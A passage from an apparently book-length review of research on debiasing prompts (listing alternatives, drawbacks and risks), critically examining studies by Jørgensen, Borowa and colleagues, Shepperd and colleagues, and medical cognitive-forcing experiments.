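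The 2002 paper was not among the retracted ones, but the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined it with five others by Sanna in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on Schimmack's blog, Replication Index. All nine effects in the six papers were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually found. Schwarz replied that he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments on hindsight. He saw no reason to doubt that the pattern would replicate, because many other studies had found it, and said that the theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. This reply defends the general idea but gives no independent support to the two studies, so the claim that long lists of risks backfire needs other evidence.

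### Software professionals who looked for more risks

The best of that evidence comes from *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010), by the Norwegian software researcher Magne Jørgensen. He ran four experiments, each with working professionals in a different country. He randomly assigned people to a short or a long search for risks, then had them make a forecast immediately afterward.

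In the first two experiments, developers estimated the work needed for a simple web system for sending seminar invitations and registering the people who accepted. In the first, developers on the short search listed the three most important risks, while those on the long search listed the most important risks without a limit. In the second, developers on the short search listed only one risk. Those on the long search spent at least five minutes recalling what had gone wrong in similar work and at least five more on what could go wrong this time, with a checklist to help. The third experiment used a larger system, a searchable database of research studies, and people on the long search also rated the probability and severity of each risk as low, medium or high. In the fourth, project managers judged whether next year's edition of the conference they were attending would succeed.

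| Participants | Average number of risks (short, long) | Median estimate in hours (short, long) | Median chance of success (short, long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5, 3.0 | 160, 150 (p = 0.3) | 80%, 80% (p = 0.10) |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0, 3.4 | 120, 80 (p = 0.2) | 80%, 85% (p = 0.2) |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0, 4.1 | 316, 200 (p = 0.09) | 70%, 80% (p = 0.05) |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9, 7.9 | not asked | 55%, 70% (p = 0.3) |

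All three estimates were lower after the long search. For the developers, success mostly meant staying within 25% of their own estimate. A lower estimate is harder to stay within, so the people who named more risks should have been less confident of success. In the second and third experiments they were more confident. In the first, the medians were equal, but the answers as a whole still tended towards greater confidence.

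Lower estimates are a problem only if they are less accurate, and Jørgensen could check this only in the third experiment. Four companies had already built the same database from nearly the same specification, taking a median of about 700 hours. Developers who named one risk estimated less than half of that, and those who named about four estimated less than a third. Three of the four companies had overrun by much more than 25%, so an estimated 20% chance of such an overrun was also too low. Nobody knows how long the seminar system in the first two experiments would have taken, so the lower estimates there could have been more accurate.

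Jørgensen asked for the *most likely* number of hours. The most likely total can stay the same however many risks people find, as with the commuter's restoration. That would explain why estimates did not rise, but not why they fell.

Rating each risk for probability and severity didn't prevent the fall in the third experiment. The developers wrote "low", "medium" or "high" and never converted these ratings into hours, so they had no hours to add to their estimates. But only the long-search group rated the risks, so the experiment can't show whether rating them made the fall slightly smaller or made it larger.

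### What seven weak results add up to

The lowest p-value in the seven tests was 0.05, and only one test reached it. All seven were one-tailed, which makes it easier to get a significant result. None is convincing on its own, but several weak results in the same direction can be stronger evidence together, and there is a standard way to combine them.

It converts each p-value into a z-score, which is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that cuts off that share of the curve. For the three estimates, p-values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.09 become 0.52, 0.84 and 1.34. Their sum is 2.71. Dividing by the square root of the number of tests gives

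2.71 / √3 = 1.56,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The same calculation for the four judgements of success gives a z-score of 2.15 and a p-value of about 0.02. A rival method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which multiplies the p-values together, gives 0.11 and 0.04. The reported p-values are rounded, so all of these figures are approximate.

If the length of the search made no difference, results like those on confidence would be fairly unusual, and results like those on the estimates would be only mildly surprising. Pooling all seven tests into one figure would be invalid, because the method assumes separate evidence and the same developers supplied both an estimate and a chance of success. A two-tailed version doubles the p-values to 0.12 for the estimates and 0.03 for confidence.

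The combined figures don't show how large the effect is or that the number of risks caused it. People who did the long search also spent more time, and in two experiments they reviewed past projects. In Ukraine, the two groups' lists differed by only half a risk on average. Jørgensen limits his conclusion to situations like the ones he set up, in which people estimate quickly, immediately after listing risks, and the longer search turns up nothing important. He chose simple systems to make sure the search wouldn't reveal major risks. If a longer search did reveal a serious problem that nobody had noticed, developers should raise their estimates, and probably would.

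### Three explanations for the same result

One possible explanation is that people become more optimistic when they find it hard to think of more risks. The Ukrainian developers seemed to have trouble finding many risks, and anyone who searches until nothing more comes to mind always finds the last one hard to think of. But Jørgensen did not ask anyone how hard the search had felt.

Another possible explanation is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. Listing risks may make a project feel familiar and manageable. In all three experiments with developers, those who did the long search were more likely to call themselves good or very good at this kind of work: 74% against 64% in Ukraine, 79% against 60% in Vietnam and 76% against 68% in Poland. The Ukrainian groups had rated their general competence about equally before the experiment, which suggests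 that the search itself raised the ratings. The conference managers fit this explanation less well. They had no influence over the event but still gave it a better chance after the long search, although that difference could easily be random.

A third possibility is that people give too much weight to the last risk they think of, which is usually a mild one. Of the 25 Polish developers on the long search, 15 rated their first risk as highly severe, but only 3 rated their last one that way. Jørgensen connects this possibility with the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, people held a hand in cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most preferred to repeat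 the longer trial, which contained more pain but ended less painfully.

This could affect the commuter's list of restoration risks. Her three risks add 18, 20 and 20 hours on average. She then thinks of a fourth, a 10% chance of losing ten hours to a missing part, which adds one hour on average and raises the total from 58 hours to 59. But if her sense of danger follows the average of the worst risk and the last one listed, it falls from 20 to 10.5.

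The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If she gives too much weight to the last risk on her list, she could finish by rereading the worst one. If the difficulty of listing risks misleads her, it should help to know that almost everyone struggles to think of ten. If she feels too much in control, neither remedy would help, and she would do better to ask how often other restorers had kept such risks under control. No one in this line of research has tested the three explanations against each other.

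### Whether ease of retrieval is a real effect

The difficulty explanation also depends on an effect that many psychologists now doubt. Weingarten and Hutchinson combined 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples. In studies where researchers tried to reproduce the original effect and asked about the thing people had listed, the average correlation was 0.25 (a Cohen's d of about 0.5). Correcting for publication bias lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.19. Weingarten and Hutchinson had to leave out the 2004 exam study because its report lacked the necessary statistics.

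Two of their findings count against the theory even if the effect is real. How easy the task felt explained only about half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. The size of the gap between "few" and "many" also hardly mattered, although going from three examples to twelve should add much more difficulty than going from five to six. The effect was smaller when people thought hard about the question or already held strong views on it, so an experienced project manager might be less affected than a beginner.

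Schimmack reanalysed the data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). When he gave larger studies more weight, the corrected effect was practically zero. He then collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were significant. He estimated that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran. His correction treats the tendency of small studies to find larger effects as a sign of selective publication, but small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. A few very large samples also pull his first result strongly towards zero.

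However, two of the large studies are hard to dismiss because they directly repeated the 1991 assertiveness experiment. Yeager and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect among 1,325 people, and neither did Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, among about 660. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the true effect on assertiveness is at most about 0.17 standard deviations based on the first study and 0.24 based on the second, well below the 0.5 in the meta-analysis. Groncki and colleagues also did not find the effect in three studies of eyewitness confidence.

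People know a lot about their own assertiveness, so a few minutes of writing may not change their opinion of it. Schimmack acknowledges that how easily examples come to mind may matter more when people have little knowledge to draw on. The stronger studies he found include some on how expensive a shop is and how much to pay for a trip to England. Someone who has never restored a car arguably has little knowledge to draw on either.

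In the most relevant recent test, a preregistered experiment in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people read ambiguous headlines and gave either two or six reasons why each was true, or why it was false. Those who argued for the headlines rated their credibility at 4.92 out of 9, compared with 3.65 for those who argued against them. Giving six reasons instead of two made no reliable difference in either direction, and a second experiment with 135 people, which added a time limit, found the same. People took 33 minutes to give six reasons and 18 minutes to give two.

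The experiment is a poor test of ease, though, because hardly anyone found the short task easy. The typical difficulty rating was 6.8 out of 9 for listing two reasons and 8.0 for listing six. If listing two already felt hard, the theory explains little about the difference between listing two and listing six.

Modest evidence suggests that a long, hurried search for risks can make professionals more confident, but it is unclear whether the difficulty of the search is the cause. The evidence is stronger that longer lists don't necessarily make people more careful.

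### How many reasons to request

No single number suits everyone, because how easy a list is to write depends on the person and the topic. A mechanic could easily name ten faults in an old car, while a commuter might struggle after four. Schwarz learned this early on, when he found that women remembered more about their relationships than men did, so they could more easily give five examples of a partner's behaviour. He now thinks researchers must pretest the numbers for each topic and each kind of participant. He also found that when a task is obviously too difficult, people blame the task and draw no conclusion from the difficulty. Asking for fifty risks might therefore mislead people less than asking for ten.

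Asking for two or three items is sensible when people will make a judgement straight afterwards. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons after testing their task on a few people, and an organisation designing a form could run a similar test. It should set the minimum below the point at which people slow down and start padding. The procedure's own minimum of one drawback and one risk for each option is low enough that few people should struggle with it.

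People given a low minimum should be free to list more risks, because the most valuable one may come last. Premortems lowered people's confidence even though they ask for every reason people can think of, perhaps because people can stop when they run out and so never fall short of a target. The commuter could likewise write down two risks, keep going for as long as more occur to her, and stop without counting them.

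How a person uses the list matters more than its length. Jørgensen recommends adding up the hours for each risk, as the commuter did for her restoration, and including an extra margin for risks that nobody has thought of. In the experiments, people listed risks and then made an estimate that could reflect how the list had made them feel. In his procedure, each further risk can only raise the total, so a minor tenth risk adds a few minutes instead of making the estimate more optimistic. Some experienced project managers already worked this way, but Jørgensen had not yet tested whether it makes estimates more accurate.

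Asking for a long list of risks can mislead people who know one option better than another. If a form demands five risks for each option, the commuter will quickly list five for her old car, which she has driven for years, but may get stuck at two for the train, which she has hardly used. If she judges by how hard it was to think of risks, the train will seem safer just because she knows less about it. She should ask a regular passenger what goes wrong before she concludes that the train is less risky.

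## Teaching the three prompts together: the software design experiments

The experiments so far mostly tested one instruction at a time. Klara Borowa of Warsaw University of Technology and her colleagues developed the complete procedure for software designers in three studies published between 2021 and 2025.

### The choices that software designers make

Suppose a chain of clinics wants a website where patients can book appointments. Early on, the team building it must decide whether to write one large program or several small ones that exchange messages, where to store the bookings, and whether to process payments itself or use another company's service. Programmers call these choices the system's architecture. They are hard to reverse because most of the later code depends on them. If the team picks a database that can't handle the number of bookings on a busy Monday, replacing it may mean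 rewriting much of the site.

Software design decisions suit a test of the prompts because they usually have several workable answers, each with drawbacks and risks. Designers also often argue about them aloud, so researchers can record their reasons. *Hidden or Formal Architects* (Borowa et al., 2026) concludes from earlier research that people with different levels of knowledge take part in these decisions, depending on the situation. A useful method therefore has to work for ordinary developers and managers as well as senior architects.

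### From a presentation to a workshop

The first study, *Is knowledge the key?*, tested whether telling people about biases is enough to reduce them. Two teams of five master's students were planning a system for a course. The researchers gave one team a presentation on anchoring, confirmation bias and optimism bias, with examples of how each might affect that team's project. The other team got no presentation. The researchers recorded the teams' meetings and marked arguments for and against each design decision as biased or unbiased. The team that had seen the presentation used the larger share of biased arguments.

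This comparison is weak evidence about presentations because it had only one team on each side. The students had chosen their own teammates, and the researchers had no recordings from before the presentation. If the informed team was more careless from the start, it could have done worse than the other team even if the presentation helped.

The recordings were more useful for showing how biased decisions came about. Typically, one student proposed the first idea that came to mind. The others seldom objected if it fitted the existing plan, but gave poor reasons for rejecting it if it meant changing an earlier decision. Most of the biased remarks were unrelated to design decisions and usually came from students reassuring each other that they were on the right course. The researchers therefore proposed that, besides the drawback prompt for whoever presents a solution, the team should list the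 drawbacks of its decisions at the end of the meeting, while it could still change them. They also planned to replace the presentation with a workshop in which students would practise.

In the 2022 study, 44 master's students in 12 teams made one design, attended the workshop, and then made another. Borowa and colleagues found that the share of biased statements fell from 54% to 36%, but the number of biases they counted fell only from 558 to 552.

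Both results can be true if people say more after the workshop. Suppose a team makes 54 biased statements and 46 unbiased ones beforehand. Afterwards it still makes 54 biased statements but now makes 96 unbiased ones, so the biased share falls from 54% to 36%. The extra unbiased arguments should help if the team weighs everything it has heard, but they change nothing if it settles on the first idea and only then discusses it. The 2022 study treated a decision as unbiased if most of the arguments about it were unbiased. Borowa and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2025 because a single argument can settle a decision.

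Reasoning improved in 10 of the 12 teams. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, 10 or more teams would have improved only about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But practice could explain the improvement, since every team had finished one design before starting the next. The two tasks also differed, and the second may have been easier to reason about.

### Pairs of colleagues in the 2025 experiment

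The 2025 experiment removed both problems by comparing people who did the same task at the same stage. Borowa and colleagues recruited pairs who had worked on the same system. In the main phase, eight pairs were students discussing a course project and eight were practitioners discussing a real system at their company. Of the 16 practitioners, 11 had more than ten years' experience. The researchers recruited the practitioners from Brazil, Germany and Poland through their own contacts, because companies had to trust them with sensitive designs.

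First, both members of a pair explained their system to a researcher and drew it as boxes and arrows. The researchers then randomly chose one of them to attend a workshop of about an hour, while the other took a break. The workshop began with a short lecture on biases and how they affect software design. The participant then used the three prompts to design a solution to an invented problem. The researcher demonstrated the prompts and helped when the participant got stuck.

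After another break, long enough for a meal, each person worked alone for up to half an hour, identifying problems with the system and suggesting improvements. They had to think aloud as they worked. In a pilot with two other pairs, colleagues had done this together, and one person kept quiet because a superior dominated the conversation. The researchers didn't use questionnaires or written answers because these would have given people time to tidy up their reasoning.

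The researchers also took care to hide who had attended the workshop from the people judging the transcripts. According to the coding guide by Borowa et al., the researcher who ran a session deleted any passage where the participant mentioned the workshop or cognitive biases. The same researcher then cut the transcript into segments, one for each design decision, and put the segments from both colleagues in random order. A second researcher marked the biases, arguments and prompts in each segment, a third reviewed the marking, and the two discussed it until they agreed.

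This is better than what most studies of spoken reasoning do, but it cannot hide everything. People who have just learned to name alternatives, drawbacks and risks will often name all three in a row, and a researcher who knows the workshop may recognise the pattern.

### Results

The table gives averages per person for the 16 pairs in the main phase, with the p-values that Borowa and colleagues published.

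| Measure | No workshop | Workshop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 4.13 | 2.75 | 0.041 |
| Confirmation bias | 3.25 | 2.44 | 0.21 |
| Optimism bias | 3.13 | 1.13 | 0.040 |
| All three biases | 10.50 | 6.31 | 0.011 |
| Biased share of arguments | 49.9% | 23.1% | 0.0008 |
| Mentions of several options | 1.75 | 3.81 | 0.0018 |
| Mentions of a drawback | 2.75 | 5.00 | 0.012 |
| Mentions of a risk | 2.13 | 3.25 | 0.069 |

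The original gives 2.24 for confirmation bias after the workshop, but its own counts for each person average 2.44.

Every measure moved in the direction the researchers hoped for. The trained person made fewer anchored statements than their colleague in nine pairs, more in three and the same number in four, and the split for optimism was the same. This improves on the 2022 result because the number of biases fell as well as the share.

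Even so, most of the fall in the share of biased arguments came from people making more unbiased ones. The average person made 7.75 biased and 8.06 unbiased arguments without the workshop, and 5.13 biased and 16.5 unbiased ones with it. If the trained participants had made no more unbiased arguments than the untrained ones, about 39% of their arguments would have been biased. The extra unbiased arguments brought the figure down to about 24%. One trained architect at a large retail company made 54 of the 183 unbiased arguments in favour of a solution.

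### How firm the results are

Borowa and colleagues tested 15 measures, each with a one-tailed test. With two-tailed tests, the p-values for anchoring and optimism would both be about 0.08, which is not significant.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the workshop had changed nothing, each of the 15 tests would still have had about a 5% chance of a significant result, for an average of 0.75 significant results. The researchers found 11. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation of the whole set, although the measures overlap so much that the 11 results are far from independent.

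The simplest way to correct for this is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. Four results pass this threshold, namely the lower share of biased arguments and the increases in unbiased arguments for a solution, mentions of several options, and counterarguments. The results for anchoring and optimism don't pass. The increase in counterarguments is doubtful, because recalculating the test from the published counts for each pair gives a p-value of about 0.008 instead of 0.0022. The correction is strict, especially when the measures overlap, so anchoring and optimism may still have changed. The best-supported finding is that trained people mentioned more options and made more good arguments.

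Single pairs also strongly affect the results. An untrained architect at the retail company made 23 of the control group's 50 optimistic statements. Without that pair, the average reduction in optimistic statements drops from 2.0 to 0.9, and the p-value rises to about 0.07. Leaving out another pair, which included a developer whose anchoring rose sharply, would have lowered the p-value for anchoring to about 0.007. Nobody should remove people after seeing their results, but with 16 pairs, one recruit more or less could have changed which biases the workshop seemed to reduce.

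### What caused the change

The workshop combined a lecture, a design exercise, personal help from a researcher and three prompts. Nobody has taught the prompts separately, so the experiment can't show whether any or all of them are necessary. The control group only took a break. Borowa and colleagues acknowledge that any activity might have produced the same improvement, and recommend giving the control group a placebo in future experiments.

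A good placebo would be a design exercise of the same length with the same researcher but without the prompts. The trained participants had already worked through one design with the researcher's help, so they had some practice before the next task and knew what the researcher wanted to hear. The practitioners also came from the researchers' own network, and people who have just been taught one-on-one to name drawbacks will probably name some out of politeness, even if they didn't find the lesson useful.

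The results for the risk prompt are also hard to interpret, because optimism bias fell by almost two thirds even though people took up this prompt, which was meant to reduce it, less than the other two. Mentions of risk rose by about half, while mentions of drawbacks rose by 82% and those of several options more than doubled. Borowa and colleagues conclude that the workshop did not fully teach people to discuss risks and suggest that researchers might replace the technique.

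That conclusion relies too heavily on the 0.05 threshold. The p-values of 0.069 for risks and 0.040 for optimism provide nearly equal evidence, so the prompt may have worked about as well as the results for optimism suggest. Or the lecture, rather than the prompt, may have reduced optimism by making people wary of sounding too sure. A first check, using the published coding of every participant, would be whether optimism fell most among those who mentioned more risks, though with 16 pairs this check would be weak. It would be better to divide new participants into groups that each learn one prompt.

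People also mentioned risks without attaching numbers to them. The workshop teaches that risks have a probability, but a statement such as "this server may stop responding" counts as a use of the prompt. In Jørgensen's experiments, developers who listed more risks and then estimated by feel became, if anything, more optimistic. The 2025 study measured optimism by confident remarks, so it can't show whether people's forecasts improved.

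### The participants who got worse

In one practitioner pair, the trained person made 23 biased statements and the untrained colleague made 6. The trained person was a developer with more than ten years' experience who worked at a marketing company. Coders classed 12 of the developer's statements as anchoring, 11 as confirmation bias and none as optimism bias. At one point the developer refused to consider restructuring part of the system because "that's what [colleague] and I have defined as the actual system".

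Borowa and colleagues attribute this to haste. The developer discussed 19 decisions in half an hour, which left at most about a minute and a half for each. The colleague discussed 9, and no other pair differed by as much. The researchers suggest that this overloaded the developer's attention, and they advise teachers to discourage people from discussing too many decisions at once.

The extra decisions account for some of the extra biases but not all, because the developer made 1.2 biased statements per decision and the colleague made 0.7. Haste or the developer's personality could explain the higher rate. The researchers had no recording of either person from before the workshop, so they can't tell whether the developer became more biased or always argued this way. Randomly choosing who attends evens out such differences only across many pairs.

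The other pairs don't support the same advice either. Trained participants discussed more decisions than their colleagues in 11 of the 18 pairs, counting the pilot, and most of them still made fewer biased statements. If listing options and drawbacks helps people notice more things to fix, discouraging them from discussing many decisions might remove some of the benefit.

A student also did worse than an untrained partner on nearly every measure. During the workshop, this student told the researcher they had read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's popular book on cognitive biases. The chief technology officer of a finance company used the three prompts less than a colleague did, and seemed to find the workshop trivial. Borowa and colleagues conclude that overconfidence makes people resist the training, and advise teachers to warn unusually confident participants.

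The officer's results fit this explanation badly. The officer used the prompts less than the colleague but made fewer biased statements (6 against 21), and a much smaller share of the officer's arguments were biased (12.5% against 37%). Either the officer already reasoned well, in which case it was fair to find the workshop trivial, or using the prompts has less to do with avoiding bias than the researchers assume. The student's case fits better, but the difference was only one biased statement (5 against 4).

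The researchers also noticed that poor counterarguments became slightly more common among practitioners after the workshop. They suspected that a workshop about drawbacks and risks leads people to produce objections without caring how good they are, and suggested asking for a fixed number of important ones. People who must find a fault could well invent a bad one, but there is little sign of this in the counts. Biased counterarguments rose from 17 to 20 across the eight practitioner pairs, and the whole rise came from one pair, in which the marketing developer made 9 and the colleague made 1. In the other seven pairs they fell from 16 to 11. Unbiased counterarguments rose from 16 to 40 across all eight pairs, so the average objection got better.

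### Whether experience makes people more biased

Practitioners made many more biased statements than students, and Borowa and colleagues suggest that experience may make people more prone to bias. Practitioners are plausibly more attached to their designs, because they have spent years on a system and have to sell it to customers, while a student loses nothing by criticising a finished course project. The options prompt is meant to reduce this attachment.

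The counts do not support it, however, because practitioners also talked much more. In the control group, practitioners averaged 15.75 biased statements each, three times the students' 5.25, but they also averaged 23.5 arguments for and against solutions, nearly three times the students' 8.1. About half of the arguments were biased in both groups. Experienced designers who say more will make more biased statements, even if each statement is no more likely to be biased.

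The claim that the workshop had a stronger effect on practitioners has the same weakness. Biased statements fell by 6 per practitioner and 2.4 per student, but the proportional drop was 38% among practitioners and 45% among students. The marketing developer greatly lowers the practitioners' figure, so the safest reading is that the experiment found no clear difference between the two groups. It was unlikely to find one anyway, because each group had only eight pairs and the students discussed university projects that differed from real systems in many ways.

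### Measuring bias by what people say

All three studies counted what people said. This is most problematic for anchoring, because coders recorded anchoring when someone's speech lacked facts and alternatives, and the workshop taught people to supply them.

Suppose two designers of the clinics' booking site have only seriously thought of one database, PostgreSQL. The untrained one says, "PostgreSQL would be best", and the coder marks anchoring. The trained one says, "We could use MySQL or PostgreSQL, and I'd go for PostgreSQL", and the coder marks a use of the options prompt and probably no anchoring. The workshop would appear to have removed a bias, even though both designers thought the same thing and made the same choice.

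The opposite error is also possible. A designer who compared five databases last year may say only "PostgreSQL would be best" because they see no need to repeat the comparison. In the 2025 experiment, participants had known their systems for a long time and had explained them to the researcher a few hours earlier, so they had some reason not to repeat themselves. In between, the trained participants had learned that the researcher wanted to hear their reasons. Some of the apparent anchoring in the control group may therefore have been participants leaving their reasons unsaid.

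Optimism and confirmation bias have the same problem, though less severely. Coders marked one participant as optimistic for saying that running tasks in parallel would "surely" speed up a process. Someone who has just heard a lecture on optimism may drop the "surely" and keep the belief. Coders marked confirmation bias when someone saw a problem but avoided discussing improvements, so it depended on more than wording. It was also the bias that fell least, and its result was the furthest from significance. One would expect this pattern if the training mostly changed how people talk, but also if confirmation bias is harder to reduce.

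The measure of the prompts has a related weakness, because counting mentions can't separate real alternatives from token ones. For example, under the coding scheme, a remark that lists four free databases of the same type counts as considering several options. These databases are nearly the same, and a designer who names them may never ask whether the bookings need that type of database at all.

Asking people what influenced them wouldn't solve the problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an earlier study in which a customer's expectations strongly affected developers' forecasts of how long a job would take, although the developers knew the customer wasn't competent to judge. When asked afterwards, the developers said these expectations had affected them a little or not at all.

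Nobody measured whether the designs got better. The researchers had each participant's drawing from before and after the task, so they could have asked outside architects to rate the proposed improvements without knowing who had attended the workshop, as Gallop's panel rated the torpedo plans. They could also have first shown a random half of the participants an anchor, such as a mediocre solution, and measured anchoring as the difference in how often the two halves proposed it. Participants' wording could not have hidden this bias, so a workshop that reduced the difference would have changed what people chose.

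### A workshop tested on developers' numbers

Shepperd and colleagues did plant anchors, but they tested estimates rather than designs. They asked professional developers how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Before answering, a random half were asked whether the number was more than 1, and the other half whether it was less than 200. Some developers had just attended a two- to three-hour workshop on biases. It covered anchoring, overconfidence and the planning fallacy and included an example task with feedback, but it did not teach the three prompts.

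Borowa and colleagues mistakenly cite this study as one that anchored developers on pessimistic estimates to counter their optimism. The researchers used high and low anchors to create a bias, and used the workshop to counter it.

410 developers from seven countries took part, 118 of them after a workshop. Estimates varied a lot between countries, so Shepperd and colleagues left three countries out of the main comparison. The average estimates among the remaining 272 people, in lines per hour, were as follows.

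| Number in the question | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92.9 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 13.2 |
| Gap | 73.7 | 24.5 |

The gap was two thirds smaller among people who had attended a workshop. The abstract gives the effect of the anchors as d = 1.19. According to the body of the paper, the workshop's own effect on the estimates was d = 0.72. In the abstract, 0.72 looks like the anchoring effect that remained, because it comes right after the statement that the workshop substantially reduced that effect.

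Because the numbers in the question were random, the gap within each column is a true anchoring effect. The comparison between the columns is less secure, because developers were not randomly assigned to the workshop. Most of those without a workshop took part in an earlier series of experiments at other companies. Even after the exclusions, everyone from Romania was in the group without a workshop, everyone from New Zealand was in the group with one, and only Poland and Ukraine had developers in both.

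In the bottom row, estimates were lower with the workshop for both anchors, at 37.7 instead of 92.9 among people who saw 200 and 13.2 instead of 19.2 among people who saw 1. A workshop that weakened both anchors should have raised the estimates of people who saw 1. Their median was 10 lines with or without a workshop. Shepperd and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the companies in the workshop group may have been more productive, that low estimates have less room to move, and that people learned to distrust flattering numbers but not unflattering ones.

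A simpler possibility is that two or three hours of hearing that people overrate themselves made the developers more modest about their own productivity, whatever number they had seen. That would shrink the gap, because high estimates had much further to fall, without making anyone better at resisting anchors. Modesty would then fail to help, or do harm, when the misleading number is too low, such as a client's hope that a job will take a week. The proportions are also a reason for some caution. Without a workshop, developers who saw 200 gave estimates 4.8 times as high as those who saw 1, and with a workshop their estimates were still 2.9 times as high.

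Nobody knew the developers' true productivity, so the study can't show whether the lower estimates were more accurate. The researchers also asked about lines of code immediately after the workshop, when people were likely to be on their guard, and did not test them again later. They think the effect may well be temporary.

This result was one reason *Is knowledge the key?* tried a presentation on students. The two findings need not conflict. A developer who has just learned about anchors can recognise a strange question about 200 lines of code and easily correct an estimate by lowering it. Students in a long meeting have to notice that the idea they are discussing is an anchor, and a lecture doesn't give them another idea to compare it with. That is a reason to teach the options prompt instead of the theory, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

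### Work that developers later undo

The amount of work people have to throw away is a measure closer to real consequences. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) summarises a field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who watched developers at work and recorded which actions they later undid, redid or discarded. Biases were involved in 45.72% of all 2,084 actions but in 70.07% of the undone ones. By those figures, developers were about 2.8 times as likely to undo a biased action as an unbiased one.

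If that holds, the biases researchers code do some harm. But researchers who see an action fail may be quicker to call it biased, much as people judge decisions by their results. The link also seems to depend on the work. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers each work for an hour on their own projects with AI coding tools, and labelled 2,013 actions using the same ten categories of bias. In this study, the categories were only weakly related to undone work. When the researchers drew up 15 new categories, biases of fixation, which resemble anchoring on an idea, led to the most undone actions.

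The method would suit the three prompts well. A developer who lists drawbacks before choosing a database should have to replace it less often, and researchers could count replacements without listening to the developers' discussions. The study would have to last months, though, because the effects of a poor choice of architecture seldom appear within an hour. Borowa and colleagues call for long studies in real workplaces. None seems to have appeared since, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 workshop with an active control group.

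## Evidence from medicine, intelligence analysis and management

The software designers used the prompts a few hours after learning them, while a researcher listened, whereas a manager who learns them on a training day has to remember them weeks later, while busy and unobserved. Very few experiments have tested whether people remember the prompts under those conditions.

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias, published between 1986 and 2022. In 62 of them, researchers changed how a choice was presented, for example by making the better option the default. Another 32 tested debiasing, which Fasolo and colleagues define narrowly as training, warnings or feedback for the person deciding. The remaining six combined the two approaches. Of the 32 debiasing experiments, 23 took place in a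 laboratory, four online and five in the field. Two of the 100 experiments dealt with group decisions, although teams and committees make many of an organisation's important choices.

None of the experiments compared the two approaches directly, so they don't show whether an organisation would gain more by teaching managers to list alternatives or by redesigning the form they fill in. Fasolo and colleagues recommend debiasing for complicated, unusual decisions, because redesigning a choice helps only if someone already knows which option is best. That is plausible, but they offer it as an idea to test.

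Studies classed as field research do not always observe people making decisions at work. Fasolo and colleagues give the study based on the Challenger launch as an example of such research, although its participants were students doing coursework.

They included experiments only from journals with at least average influence, which may be less likely to publish null results. They also left out choices in which the best option depends on personal preference. This makes answers easy to score, but it removes many of the decisions for which people would want the three prompts. The commuter's choice between buying the car and taking the train, for example, depends partly on how much she minds crowds.

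The review also leaves out accountability, the requirement that people justify their decisions to someone else. Fasolo and colleagues note that accountability reduces some biases and worsens others. In practice, its effects would be hard to separate from those of the prompts, because an employee who lists drawbacks on a form usually knows that a manager will read them.

### Doctors who look for another diagnosis

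Medicine has more tests of debiasing than most professions. In *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, Ludolph and Schulz (2018) reviewed 87 studies and judged 60 at least partly successful. But only 13 of the 87 tested health professionals, and the rest tested the general public.

Counting successes also gives a small improvement the same weight as a large one. In an early version of the review, *Debiasing Medical Judgments and Decision-Making*, Ludolph and Schulz (2016) classed 27 of 67 experiments as complete successes and 17 as partial ones. They criticised researchers for relying on unrepresentative groups such as undergraduates and for saying too little about how they chose their sample sizes.

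Evidence from nursing and social work is even scarcer. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) cites a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing, only five of which tested a way to reduce it. In *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues found only four relevant studies.

The doctor's version of the options prompt is to ask what else could explain the symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. Medical teachers call habits like this cognitive forcing strategies. A doctor learns to recognise situations where a particular mistake is likely and takes a step to counter it. For instance, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray may stop looking and miss a dislocated finger, so she learns to search again after the first finding.

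Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this training on 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada. The students did a four-week emergency medicine placement in groups. The first eight groups (145 students) attended a 90-minute seminar, while the next three (46 students) spent that time studying on their own.

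The seminar covered two mistakes, stopping after the first diagnosis and choosing a common disease because it comes to mind easily (availability bias). Students practised on cases and got feedback. More than three weeks later they took a computer examination in which six of the 48 questions tested what the seminar had taught. Two of the six had a second diagnosis to find, two looked as if they had one but didn't, and two had an uncommon disease as the right answer.

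| Result | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Got it right, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups were more likely to name a second diagnosis when there was none than to look for one when it existed. In a hospital, these false alarms would lead to unnecessary tests, which is a drawback of always asking "what else?"

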